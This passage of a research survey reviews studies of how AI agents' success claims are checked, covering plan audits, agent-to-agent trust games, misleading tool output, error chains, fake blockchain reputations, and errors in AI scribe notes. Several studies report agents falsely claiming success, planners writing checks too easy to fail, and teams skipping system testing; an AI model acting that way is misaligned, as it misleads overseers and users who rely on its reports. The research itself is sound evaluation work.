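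The proof also requires each condition to stay true after its check has passed, but Deng doesn't state this assumption. If the agent passes a test on a file in step 2 and breaks that file in step 5, every check may have passed even though the program no longer works. Running all the checks again at the end would close this gap.

Whether a check is sound also depends on how its result is described. Suppose a plan tests a counter by having 32 parallel threads each add one to it 20,000 times, and gets the correct total of 640,000. If *g<sub>s</sub>* is the claim that the counter is safe for parallel use, the check is unsound, because a faulty counter can reach the right total by luck. If *g<sub>s</sub>* is only the claim that the total was right in this run, the check is sound but no longer implies the goal. Deng treats soundness as something the code guarantees, which fits only the narrower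 claim, so any weakness in a check becomes a weakness in coverage.

### Whether the checks cover the goal

A programmer can establish enforcement by reading the code and confirming that every route to "done" goes through a check. Reading the code can't establish coverage, which is whether the checks test what the user asked for, because the user writes the goal in ordinary language and someone has to interpret it. Lean proofs have the same weakness, since a proof can be valid even when its formal statement doesn't match the intended theorem.

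Deng saw checks fail to cover the goal when a weak model planned seven small programming tasks. Autopilot reported three false successes, each after the agent passed every check in a plan that didn't match the goal. One goal asked for a file called `hello.py` and a set of tests. The planner dropped the dot, so the checks looked for `hellopy.py`, and none of them covered the tests. Another goal asked for a program that evaluates arithmetic expressions and rejects malicious input, which the plan reduced to a function that adds two integers. Deng also describes a goal that listed five kinds of unsafe file path to reject, including absolute paths and drive letters. The plan's only check was that the function raised an error, and one line of code could pass it.

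This leads to an obvious objection. If a model writes its own checks, it can write easy ones, whether through carelessness or because training has rewarded it for finishing. Deng's answer is the audit in step 2. The first part is a 61-line script that uses no language model, so it can't share the planner's misunderstandings. It applies rules such as these:

- Every Python filename in the goal must appear in the plan.
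- If the goal mentions tests, the plan must mention them too.
- If the goal mentions rejecting bad input, the plan must contain a word such as "reject" or "ValueError".

The script caught all three bad plans, each time because a filename was missing. If a plan passes the script, a language model compares it with the goal. In a separate trial, this model detected subtler faults, such as a plan that counted to 100 when the goal specified 15.

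The audit works well against careless omissions but poorly against checks that are too easy to pass. The script looks for words and doesn't measure how demanding a check is. It also searches the plan's descriptions of its steps, so a plan could include steps described as writing tests and rejecting malicious input, check only that the files exist, and still satisfy all three rules. The single check in the file-path example would satisfy the rule about bad input. The language model might flag such plans, but its judgment is a proxy, and Deng does not rely on it for the guarantee.

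Users can also supply the criteria themselves. Guidance for Claude Fable 5, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, recommends giving the model success criteria to check its results against, for example with the `/goal` command in Anthropic's coding tool. This keeps the planner from weakening the goal, though users can forget requirements too.

### The comparison with other designs

With strong models, there were no false reports of success for the checks to prevent. In a pilot with four small programming tasks, Deng compared Autopilot with ReAct, a common design in which the model works in a single session until it decides to stop. Both used the same strong model, and neither reported a false success. There were still none after Deng added three harder tasks and a second strong model.

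The main comparison used 20 small programming exercises with traps and 50 real software repairs from SWE-bench Lite. Deng ran each of the 70 tasks with three models and five random seeds, for 1,050 runs per design, and judged correctness with tests hidden from the agents. The two other designs were Reflexion, in which a model reviews its failed attempts and tries again, and StateFlow, which also follows a plan of steps but can report success without passing a check.

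| Outcome | Autopilot | Reflexion | StateFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported success, work correct | 80 | 92 | 293 |
| Reported success, work wrong | 10 (0.95%) | 85 (8.10%) | 263 (25.05%) |
| Work correct, success not reported | 32 | 199 | 6 |
| Work not correct, no success reported | 928 | 674 | 488 |

(Deng's own table gives 85 correct reports for Autopilot, but its outcomes would then add up to 1,055. The percentages in the text imply 80.)

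When Autopilot reported success, it was right 89% of the time, compared with 52% for Reflexion and 53% for StateFlow. All ten of Autopilot's false successes occurred with the strongest of the three models. With that model, StateFlow reported a false success in 64.57% of runs.

Most of the difference from StateFlow seems to come from the audit, although Deng credits the enforced checks. The audit refused 866 of Autopilot's 1,050 runs before the agent had done any work. Of the 184 runs that went ahead, 10 (5.4%) ended in a false success. That rate is a better measure of how often an approved plan let a wrong result through than the 0.95% across all runs.

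Most of the refusals were on software repairs. Autopilot completed none of its 750 repair runs correctly and falsely reported success on five. Deng writes that the system could not solve these repairs within the ten-minute limit, but the totals imply that the audit rejected at least 683 of the runs, probably because bug reports often mention several files and the script rejects any plan that leaves one out. StateFlow reported only 10 false successes on the small exercises, so refusing every repair and giving the exercises to StateFlow would also have produced a false success rate of 0.95%. On the exercises alone, Autopilot's rate was 1.67% and StateFlow's was 3.33%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

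Deng, an independent researcher, both designed and tested the system, so someone else needs to repeat the result. In the first run of the two rival designs, a rejected software setting kept the models from producing any output, and the scoring program counted every missing output as a false claim of success. Deng found the fault and repeated all 2,100 runs. The published 95% interval for Autopilot, 0.38% to 1.62%, is probably too narrow, because it treats repeated runs of the same task and model as independent.

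StateFlow claimed success in 35% of the runs in which it produced no correct work. Advani found a similar rate, 36%, for customer-service agents, which gives some reassurance that StateFlow was a fair baseline. Reflexion claimed success in 11% of such runs and Autopilot in 1%.

### Finished work that goes unreported

Autopilot sometimes produces a correct result without reporting it. In the four-task pilot, it wrote correct programs for all four tasks but reported only two, because the 15-minute limit expired before the last check had run. ReAct reported all four, since Deng counted any normal exit as a claim of success. In the main comparison, Autopilot left 32 of its 112 correct results unreported.

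Other designs also leave correct results unreported, but without the same protection against false claims. Reflexion left 199 of 291 correct results unreported and still made 85 false claims. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) describes similar behaviour in embodied agents, which move around and handle objects. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes but never reported it in 201 of them, and usually kept moving around instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to report a finished task in only four episodes.

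The larger drawback for Autopilot is that some work never starts. In another pilot, the audit blocked 7 of 35 runs that would otherwise have produced correct programs. With the weak model that lost the dot in `hello.py`, Autopilot reported two true successes and three false ones without the audit, and no successes of either kind with it.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm a false success does. Suppose a correct report is worth 1 to the user, a false one costs *c*, and every other outcome counts as zero. On the figures in the table, Autopilot is better than StateFlow when

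$$80 - 10c > 293 - 263c,$$

which means when *c* is above about 0.84. For a job that runs overnight and feeds into other work, a false success could easily cost more than that. If someone is going to test the result in the morning anyway, it probably costs much less, and StateFlow's extra 213 correct results are worth having.

The average also obscures how much the reliability of Autopilot's success reports depended on the task. On the small exercises, 80 of its 85 reports of success were correct. On the repairs, all five were wrong, so a user who trusted Autopilot because of the exercises would have been misled every time it claimed to have fixed a real bug.

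## AI agents that rely on other agents' claims

AI agents increasingly build on other agents' reports of success. Like a person, an agent can often check such a report by opening the file, but checking takes time, money or tool calls. A mistake it doesn't catch may carry through many later steps before a person sees the result.

### An experiment that puts a price on checking

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measures trust by how rarely an agent pays to check its teammates. The experiment is an escape-room game for four agents:

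1. Each agent gets its own arithmetic puzzle. The four answers together form a password.
2. For the other three puzzles, an agent can see which teammates have endorsed an answer, but not the answer itself.
3. In each round an agent can pass, spend one of its four coins to see another puzzle and solve it, or submit a password made from the endorsed answers.
4. A correct password frees every surviving agent, and a wrong one kills the agent that submitted it. If nobody submits a password, the game kills an agent at random.
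5. Agents that escape keep their unspent coins as their score.

Three of the agents ran on the model under test. The fourth, D, followed a script, so Chen could decide when it was wrong. The others had to infer D's mistakes from conflicting answers or from the death of a teammate who had submitted a password. To separate trust from general caution, Chen compared each model with the same model playing without memory of earlier games.

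| Checks per game | No memory | D always right | D wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

With a reliable D, the first four models checked roughly 60% to 85% less than without memory. The amount of checking changed much less for the two smaller models.

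After D failed once early on, Gemini 3.1 Pro checked about as much over the next ten games as it did without memory. Opus kept about 78% of its reduction in checking and GPT-5.1 kept about 68%, while Sonnet checked no more than if D had never failed.

These figures count checks on the whole team. After the failure, GPT-5.1 spent 48% of its checks on D, up from 7% without memory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro spent 28%, up from 3%. The two Claude models spent only about a quarter of theirs on D, so they didn't single it out.

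The models checked D less as it kept giving right answers, but by the end of the 11 games most still checked it more than they checked a partner that had never failed. The timing of failures also mattered. When D failed in the first two games, 57% of Sonnet's checks in the remaining games went to D, compared with 24% when D failed in games one and five. For Opus the figures were 53% and 37%. Chen suggests that agents carry their history forward as a compressed story, in which two failures look like a pattern only if they happen in a row.

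Chen ran only five to ten series of games in each condition with memory, and the puzzles were easy, so the exact percentages may not apply to other work.

### When a good record justifies less checking

In a simplified case, an agent has four coins and is unsure only of D's answer, which is wrong with probability *p*. If it submits the password unchecked, it expects to keep 4(1 − *p*) coins. If it checks first, it keeps three. Checking therefore leaves it with more coins on average only if *p* is above one quarter.

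Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a short record, puts the chance of a wrong answer at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* right answers and no wrong ones. The chance falls below a quarter after three right answers, or after six if D failed once at the start. So it was reasonable for the models to check a reliable D much less, and to take longer to trust a D that had failed. By the last game, an agent that still paid to check a D that had failed only once was more careful than the payoffs justified.

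The same record can be far too short when more is at stake. If accepting a wrong answer is a hundred times as bad as having to run a check, an agent following the rule stops checking only after 99 right answers in a row. An agent that stopped after three would be overtrusting its partner, even if the partner's next answer was right.

A clean record is also good evidence only if mistakes would have been discovered. In the escape room, a wrong password exposes a mistake at once. In customer service, an agent can report a hundred refunds without anyone checking the database, so the lack of complaints is only weak evidence that it made them. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, adds that a provider can replace the model behind an agent without changing how it advertises the agent, in which case the record describes a different system from the one now in use.

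Random spot checks protect against both problems, but slowly. An agent that checks a random 10% of its partner's claims still has about a 10% chance of having caught none of the errors after its partner has made 22.

Too much checking can also do harm. GPT-5.1 earned the most coins in every version of the game and Gemini 2.5 Flash the fewest, and 99% of Flash's deaths came in rounds when nobody submitted a password. Chen concludes that making agents check as much as possible is not a safety policy. That conclusion applies when delay is harmful, as in this game, where someone dies in every round without a submission. If waiting were harmless, Flash's caution would only have reduced its earnings.

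### A wrong claim with and without the means to check it

Chen's agents could always buy a check if they had a coin left. In *The Civilization Framework*, Liu (2026) instead varied whether an agent had the tools to check a claim, so the experiment is the most direct evidence on how coverage affects what agents accept.

The agent, Claude Opus 5, had to answer 53 factual questions that it couldn't answer from memory. With full verification, it could search the web, open pages and run code, using up to eight tool calls. With restricted verification, it could only search, up to three times. In most conditions the prompt also contained an answer that supposedly came from another agent. The wrong answers were near misses, such as the date a paper was accepted instead of the date the journal received it. Liu ran each combination four times per question, for 1,908 trials in total.

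| What the agent received | Verification | Correct | Adopted the wrong claim | Average confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No claim | Full | 97.6% | – | 91.3 |
| Wrong claim first | Full | 95.3% | 4.2% | 90.9 |
| Wrong claim first, labelled unverified | Full | 98.6% | 1.4% | 92.1 |
| Wrong claim after giving its own answer | Full | 98.1% | 1.4% | 95.1 |
| No claim | Restricted | 32.5% | – | 45.5 |
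| Wrong claim first | Restricted | 34.0% | 54.2% | 69.2 |
| Wrong claim first, labelled unverified | Restricted | 33.5% | 49.5% | 63.6 |
| Wrong claim after giving its own answer | Restricted | 37.8% | 31.6% | 63.4 |
| Correct claim first | Restricted | 99.5% | – | 77.2 |

With full verification, the wrong claim did almost no damage. With restricted verification, the agent adopted it more than half the time, yet its accuracy did not fall because the claim mostly replaced answers that would have been wrong anyway. The harm came from the rise in the agent's confidence, from 45.5 to 69.2. The lower confidence gave some sign that the agent was guessing. The higher confidence made the wrong answer it passed on look much more dependable, so a third agent reading that answer would have had less reason to check it.

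Liu also analysed the results without the 27 questions that the agent never answered correctly using search alone. Comparing these results with the full set shows that the agent adopted the wrong claim about 81% of the time on those 27 questions and about 27% of the time on the other 26. When the claim was correct, the agent answered the 27 questions correctly 99% of the time. So where it couldn't work out the answer itself, it was only slightly more likely to accept a true claim than a false one.

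The label was meant to make the agent treat the claim as a hypothesis to test, but with restricted verification the agent had few ways to test it. Adoption fell by only 4.7 points, and whether the effect is statistically significant depends on which questions are included. Having the agent answer first helped more. With restricted verification, it gave up a correct answer for the wrong claim in only 2 of 68 cases, but replaced a wrong answer with the claim in 64 of 141.

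Liu treats all these results as exploratory because a planned quality check failed. The agent exceeded its limit on tool calls in 15.5% of trials. It also undercounted its calls in 30% of trials and never overcounted them. The difference between 4.2% and 54.2% is too large for the extra calls to explain easily, but 54.2% is not a typical rate, because the experiment used one model and deliberately chose questions that are hard to answer by search alone. Each trial contained a single claim, so the experiment didn't test whether seeing some claims checked makes an agent trust the unchecked ones beside them.

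In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that the type of tool also affects confidence. They tested a small model on questions it got wrong with and without tools. On one set of trivia questions, training it to use web search raised its average confidence in wrong answers from 0.88 to 0.95. On one set of mathematics problems, training it to run code lowered the figure from 0.97 to 0.89. Running code can show that an answer fails, whereas a search nearly always returns something that looks relevant. However, they tested the two tools on different kinds of question, which may explain part of the contrast.

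### Wrong messages that override good evidence

An agent may accept a wrong claim even when it has the evidence against it. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five models the passages or database descriptions they needed to answer a question, then added another agent's draft answer. Of 2,667 questions that the models could answer correctly alone, they got 297 (11.1%) wrong after reading the draft. The rate reached 32% for one combination of model and task. The overall rate was probably higher when the draft was wrong, because the 2,667 questions include some where the draft was right.

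In 77 of 82 cases that Gong and colleagues examined, the model copied the draft's specific mistake. It often cited the correct evidence in its written reasoning and then gave the wrong answer. Calling the draft "unverified tool output" made no measurable difference, nor did telling the model to put the evidence first. Letting the model answer before it saw the draft did not help either, whereas Liu's agent nearly always kept its correct answers. The two studies used different models, and Liu's agent could also run new searches.

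Ignoring all drafts would not help, because for models that had the evidence, the benefit from right drafts and the harm from wrong ones nearly cancelled out. On a database task where 61% of drafts were wrong, a filter that removed suspect drafts would help only if about 66% or more of the drafts it removed were wrong. On a reading task where 13% of drafts were wrong, the threshold was about 94%.

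Agents are also more likely to question a claim when they can't use it. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, added an unsupported statement to school mathematics problems. One problem gave no prices. When the question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio", the model noticed that the price was missing and replied that the total in dollars could not be determined. When the question instead began by saying that Jones sold each item for $3, the same model accepted that price without question, multiplied 14 by 3 and answered $42.

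Across four models, the share of replies stating that the question couldn't be answered was 8 to 30 percentage points lower when the added statement was usable. The difference was smaller for larger models, but the largest had only 26 billion parameters. Accepting the price can be reasonable, since a person who says "given that" is often asking the model to assume something, and nobody had told these models to rely only on the original problem. But it becomes dangerous when the price comes from another agent's mistake, because the mistake has the same form as a legitimate assumption.

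The pattern did not hold for models acting as judges. When Madiraju asked them whether a worked solution followed, they passed 78% to 99% of solutions with a necessary step deleted. The largest judge flagged invented facts 29.3% of the time and missing steps 4.7% of the time. Not every pass is an error, because a judge could reasonably pass a solution if the missing step was obvious. Still, the rates suggest that a model's ability to notice gaps when it answers a question is a poor predictor of what it will notice when it checks another model's answer.

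### Tool output that misleads the agent and its checker

Both the agent and its checker may rely on the same incomplete description of what a tool did. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, found this in a research assistant for a historical archive in New York. When a user asked for documents from 1920, the search tool returned 20, its maximum, with the message "Found 20 document(s)". The archive had 4,772 from that year. The tool had worked as designed, but its output didn't show the agent that 4,752 documents were missing.

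Jeffries tested 40 such cases with two versions of the output, the misleading one and one that stated what was missing. Three models answered each case five times per version. The main results cover 32 of the cases.

| What the misleading output left out | False claims, misleading output | False claims, clear output |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a document was not searched | 100% | 8% |
| The list of results was cut short | 62% | 0% |
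| A page number was only an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| A number identified a document, not a scan | 100% | 94% |

The clear version often included instructions, such as not to tell the user that a word was absent, as well as extra facts, so the improvement isn't due to the facts alone.

In a further test, other models checked 46 false answers that agents had based on misleading output about incomplete searches or lists. The models gave two verdicts on each answer, and Jeffries varied both the question and the evidence.

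| Question put to the checker | Tool output only | With the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 88 of 92 accepted (96%) | 56 of 92 accepted (61%) |
| Is the answer correct? | 90 of 92 accepted (98%) | 0 of 92 accepted |

Asking a checker whether an answer was correct did not help when the checker lacked the facts, and giving it the facts without asking about correctness helped only partly. Similarly, the judges of customer-service agents needed both the relevant records and instructions to assess the outcome. A checker that compares an answer with the tool's output can correctly find that the output supports the answer, even when the answer is false because the output left something out. The test included only false answers, so it doesn't show how many true ones the same checkers would have rejected.

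The fourth kind of error was the hardest to fix. The archive numbered its documents and its page scans separately, and all but two of the 17,807 document numbers were also valid scan numbers for unrelated items. An agent that used a document number as a scan number got a real scan of the wrong item. Checking that the scan existed would not have caught the error, just as checking that a cited case exists doesn't show that it supports the point. Better labels hardly helped, and Jeffries recommends having the software reject the wrong kind of number.

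These cases came from faults already found in one system, so the rates don't show how common such faults are. Other systems probably have similar faults. When Jeffries had coding agents look for them in two popular open-source agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, the agents found one in each.

### How errors build up along a chain

If every agent in a chain must be right for the result to be right, and each is right with probability *r* independently of the others, a chain of *n* agents succeeds with probability

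$$r^n.$$

Mittal uses this formula in a simulated market of agents. If each agent is right 55% of the time, a chain of five succeeds about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Mittal chose the 55% figure, assumed that errors are independent and queried no language model. By the same arithmetic, if each agent is right 92% of the time and a check at every step catches and corrects half of the errors, each step succeeds 96% of the time and the chain of five about 82%.

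Real chains may do better than the formula suggests. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the equivalent formula for failure as a coarse upper bound, because later agents can partly make up for earlier mistakes. Agents built on similar models also tend to fail on the same inputs. This concentrates failures in fewer tasks, so the chain succeeds more often than the formula predicts. But it makes a second agent's agreement less informative, because both agents may be making the same mistake.

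Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, measured how errors affect later steps in an actual chain of four agents. The first agent extracted figures from company filings, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third wrote a report, and the fourth reviewed it without seeing the filings. They altered 346 of the first agent's figures. In their example, the first agent's output gives a cost as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The second agent calculates a false growth rate from it, the third uses that rate to write a paragraph about supply problems, and the reviewer approves the paragraph because it is consistent.

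They compared three versions of the chain, using a program that matched numbers against the source.

| Where the program checked the numbers | Planted errors that survived | Reports free of planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 60.7% | 18.6% |
| After the last agent | 58.4% | 20.0% |
| After every agent | 16.2% | 68.6% |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether it happens. Their comparison doesn't quite show this, because the early checks passed corrections to the next agent while the final one could only detect errors. In a separate experiment with a different model, similar matching detected 67% of the planted errors in the final text. A final check that could send the report back might therefore do much better than 58.4%. Checking early still has a clear advantage, since the first check alone caught 75.4% of the errors, before other agents had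 turned the figures into calculations and prose.

In about a third of the cases where an error was caught, the next agent left out the correction. The average quality rating was also lower, at 3.93 out of 5 compared with 4.44 when checking was done only at the end.

Errors that nobody planted can spread just as far. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded steps between the original error and the first visible symptom. Often, one agent formed a false belief and sent it to another, which acted on it. In one of the systems, 90% of the failed runs contained evidence against the error, but no agent had used that evidence. The study traced only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents correct one another in time.

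### Checks that no agent is responsible for

In a team, each agent may also assume that testing the finished product is someone else's job. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had agents write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either one agent wrote the whole program, or a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. Any of these agents could have run the finished program on the patient records provided.

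With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases that the program caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team of agents built it than when a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. Teams using Mythos Preview tested the whole program less often and were less likely to try to fix the problems they found. Across all five models, these differences in testing, finding and fixing problems statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The language model that labelled the transcripts knew each run's outcome, which may have biased its labels. In a second task, recommending news articles, the same behaviours explained much less.

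Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when they were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole system, with the power to change any part of it, and to give every agent a written safety specification. Part of the gap may reflect a different trade-off between the team's goals rather than a mistake, since missing more patients also saved money, which was the other goal.

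### Reputation as a proxy

An agent that meets an unfamiliar agent has no record of its own to judge it by. Mittal argues that a market of such agents can behave like the used-car market in the economist George Akerlof's analysis, where sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers don't. An unreliable agent can advertise the same abilities as a reliable one, so callers can't tell them apart and offer every agent the same average level of trust. A provider that spends money on reliability then earns nothing extra for it and has a reason to stop.

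Mittal's simulation starts with half the providers investing in reliability, and almost all of them stop within a few rounds. The outcome changes if keeping up a false claim costs a provider more than it gains from making the claim. Test tasks with known answers and a public record of past results can both raise that cost. But the quality of a reputation depends on the ratings behind it, and ratings are a proxy unless they come from checked results.

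*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the use of ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on public blockchains and publishing feedback about them. By 13 May 2026, the three blockchains studied had more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 pieces of feedback. Xiong and colleagues could rarely connect the feedback to an interaction that anyone could verify. The median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation was between 0.3 and 5.5 US cents, which is far too little to deter someone who could gain even a dollar from a false claim.

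| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged as coordinated | Rated agents with no valid feedback once flagged reviews are removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | 90.6% | 86.8% |

The flags identify patterns of behaviour and don't prove fraud in each case, but an agent that chose partners by these scores would often rely on reviews from one group using many accounts. The standard also provides for independent checks of agents' work, but these were not yet running. A company that records the test results of its own agents avoids many of these problems because it knows where the results came from.

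An agent can also ask for evidence with each claim. *PCM* (2026) describes a system in which an agent's messages carry records of its tool calls, signed by a service the agent can't control. If one agent asks another to pay a $120 refund, the second can check the records behind the request before it pays. This would expose an agent that reports a failed tool call as a success. It would not have helped with the archive search, because a signed record would have accurately shown that the tool returned "Found 20 document(s)".

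## Readers of partly checked material: clinical notes and study guides

A signed record can show an AI agent exactly what a tool returned, but people who read AI-written text rarely get anything as precise. A doctor may open a note that an AI drafted and a colleague signed in a hurry, and a student may study from an AI-written guide that a tutor has approved. Neither can see which statements someone checked against the facts, so they have to guess how far to trust each one.

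### An error count for AI scribes

AI scribes listen to a medical consultation and draft the note for the patient's record. The main safeguard is that a clinician reviews and signs every note. In Great Britain, a scribe that summarises a consultation for a clinician to review does not count as a medical device, and this classification depends on the review. But a signature doesn't show how closely the clinician read the note. Lawyers have similarly signed briefs without looking up the cases cited in them.

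In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) counted the errors in notes from three commercial scribes. They ran the same 142 consultations through all three products, mostly in August 2026. One product wrote two versions of each note, which brought the total to 565 notes. None of the consultations involved a real patient; they were recordings of British doctors with actors as patients, American clinic visits, and scenarios that the researchers wrote.

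The count had two stages:

1. Claude Opus 5 went through every note 12 times, usually looking for one type of error at a time. It suspected 13,678 errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review.
2. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each compared every remaining suspicion with the note and the transcript. Their instructions were to reject it if they could defend doing so. When they disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided.

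This panel confirmed about one in ten of the suspected errors, 618 in all. These came to roughly 265 distinct errors, because several searches could find the same one. At least one confirmed error appeared in 177 of the 565 notes, or 31.3% (95% interval 27.0% to 35.6%).

Some notes of telephone consultations described a physical examination. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded a definite aspirin allergy. That could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone with a suspected heart attack. Another note named a patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug, when the patient's real name was inaudible.

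The products had no access to patient records, which in a hospital or surgery might supply the patient's name and sex and the date of the visit. Leaving out invented identities and dates lowers the rate to 24.8%. Fox and colleagues had no doctor-written notes of the same consultations, so they couldn't tell whether the scribes do better or worse than doctors.

The strictness of the review matters much more. Fox and colleagues repeated the review on a sample of 115 notes, using one of the same models and the same evidence, but asked whether a reasonable reviewer would want the point corrected before signing. The model confirmed 79.0% of the suspected errors, compared with 9.3% under the strict instruction, and the share of notes with an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. Even with the strict instruction, GPT-5.5 on its own found errors in 54.8% of the notes. The figure of "one note in three"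 therefore depends on a demanding standard of proof, and a clinic can't compare it with another product's error rate without knowing how strict that count was.

### Common errors and provable errors

The panel confirmed some types of suspected error far more often than others.

| Suspected error | Number reviewed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or measurement | 115 | 32.2% |
| Fabricated fact | 395 | 24.6% |
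| Wrong person or source | 135 | 20.7% |
| Fact missing from the note | 1,284 | 6.1% |
| Text under the wrong heading | 887 | 5.2% |
| Plan or possibility written as done or definite | 552 | 4.5% |

A reviewer can check a suspected dose error by comparing two numbers. To confirm an omission, the reviewer also has to decide that the fact belonged in the note, and a reviewer told to reject every suspected error they defensibly can will usually find a reason to say it didn't. The final count may therefore depend as much on how easy errors are to prove as on how common they are. Omissions make up 23.1% of the confirmed errors, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits by human reviewers. If the panel had confirmed suspected omissions as often as suspected fabrications, the search for omissions would have produced about 315 confirmed errors instead of 78.

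The rival explanation is that the suspicions about omissions were more often mistaken. To test this, Fox and colleagues had GPT-5.5 re-examine 40 suspected omissions that the panel had rejected.

| Why the panel rejected the omission | Cases |
|---|---|
| The missing fact was unimportant | 17 |
| This kind of note didn't need it | 9 |
| The fact appeared elsewhere in the note | 10 |
| The rejection was wrong | 3 |
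| The transcript never contained the fact | 1 |

Only the last case was plainly a false suspicion. The ten in which the fact appeared elsewhere could count as false or justified, since a doctor who looks for an allergy in the allergy section may miss it under another heading. In most of the other rejections, the fact was missing but the panel didn't think it mattered.

Some evidence supports the panel's judgment. A physician reviewed ten of the rejections, gave a verdict on eight and found none of those eight wrong. Among suspicions the panel rated as highly important, it confirmed omissions about as often as errors in general (15.3% and 15.7%). However, two clinicians saw 13 rejected suspicions of various kinds, all rated important, and called every one a genuine error. But they accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw, including the confirmed errors, so they may have tended to agree with whatever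 the system flagged.

The explanation probably differs by type of error. The model confirmed 88.5% of the suspicions about misplaced text under the lenient instruction and 4.3% under the strict one, so the strict standard accounts for nearly all of that low rate. For omissions, the low rate mostly reflects judgments about importance, which can't be settled from the transcript. Nobody audited the rejected suspicions about plans recorded as already carried out, so either explanation could be right. Those errors can be serious. In two groups of confirmed findings of this kind, 44 of the 46 could plausibly have changed a patient's care or safety. The 46 include an ECG recorded as performed when it still had to be booked.

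Automated review has a similar weakness. Fox and colleagues report that LLM judges could usually tell notes with added or altered content from clean ones, scoring 0.79 to 0.94 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. On notes with missing content, they scored only 0.50 to 0.63. A clinic that used such a judge would remove many invented details but leave most omissions. The signing doctor would then do better to recall what the patient said and look for it in the note than to reread the note. Nobody has measured which errors doctors catch when they sign these notes.

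### A course with an expert-verified label

Readers can learn from a label that someone has checked a text, but rarely how. *Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) studied a compulsory first-year economics course at a British university, with five weeks of microeconomics followed by five of macroeconomics. In 2024/25, the macroeconomics lecturer used Google's NotebookLM, which generates material from documents its user uploads, to make for each week a podcast, frequently asked questions and a study guide with a quiz. A graduate teaching assistant compared everything with the course materials and revised or regenerated the weak parts. Students received the materials with her name and the label "AI-generated and academically verified".

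The microeconomics half had no such materials, and neither half had them the year before, so Dang and Nguyen could compare how each half's marks changed between the two years. Each year had 85 students, and each half of the exam was worth 50 marks.

| | 2023/24 | 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|
| Average mark, microeconomics | 35.87 | 34.26 |
| Average mark, macroeconomics | 34.12 | 34.85 |
| Students below 30, microeconomics | 6 | 16 |
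| Students below 30, macroeconomics | 20 | 9 |

Relative to microeconomics, the average mark in macroeconomics rose by 2.34, and the share of students below 30 marks, the boundary for an upper-second-class result, fell by 24.7 percentage points. The average gain depends on a few students. When Dang and Nguyen removed the eight lowest scorers in macroeconomics from the first year, it shrank to 1.41 marks and was no longer statistically significant. The share of students below 30 marks still fell by 19.9 points.

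Much of the relative improvement comes from microeconomics marks falling. Students revised for both halves together, so they may have moved time to the half with new materials. If so, students who did better in one half should have done worse in the other, but the correlation between the two marks rose from 0.28 to 0.48. The rise was not statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence against this explanation. The study's design also doesn't separate the effect of checking from the effect of extra podcasts and quizzes, because no students received the same materials unchecked.

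A research assistant took notes on conversations with 36 students, and on their feedback, to learn how they saw the label. Several had expected the AI to make mistakes and felt reassured because they knew the teaching assistant (GTA) from tutorials. "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA," one said. Dang and Nguyen conclude that the label encouraged students to use the materials without ending their scrutiny. One student did say it made them more critical, but that student had stopped asking whether the material was right and started asking deeper questions about it. Another could now concentrate on "understanding rather than fact-checking", and a third "relaxed". These students seem to have largely stopped checking facts, though nobody recorded how often they had checked before.

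Readers could reasonably relax if the check was good, since it covered everything under the label. But it compared the materials with the course documents without testing whether those documents were correct, and nobody counted the errors that remained. The teaching assistant estimated that producing and checking a week's materials took about 30 minutes. The podcast was ten minutes long, so if she listened to all of it, she had at most about 20 minutes for everything else.

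Dang and Nguyen also warn that a label can still reassure students after the checking has become cursory, for example because the amount of material has grown faster than the time allotted to checking it. They did not observe this, but base the warning on earlier research in which people watched automated systems less closely as the systems seemed more reliable. The warning is plausible here because the label would look the same after three minutes of checking as after 30. Dang and Nguyen recommend recording who checked what, and when.

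They also suspect that an unknown checker's name would reassure students less. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024), however, found that warnings from an AI, fact-checkers, other users and the platform all reduced trust in false posts, with only small differences between sources. The source may matter more when a label reassures readers than when it warns them.

The words "AI-generated" may have had their own effect, but the evidence on such labels conflicts. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that the labels made people doubt even true headlines, while The Debrief describes a study in which an AI label made false claims seem more factual.

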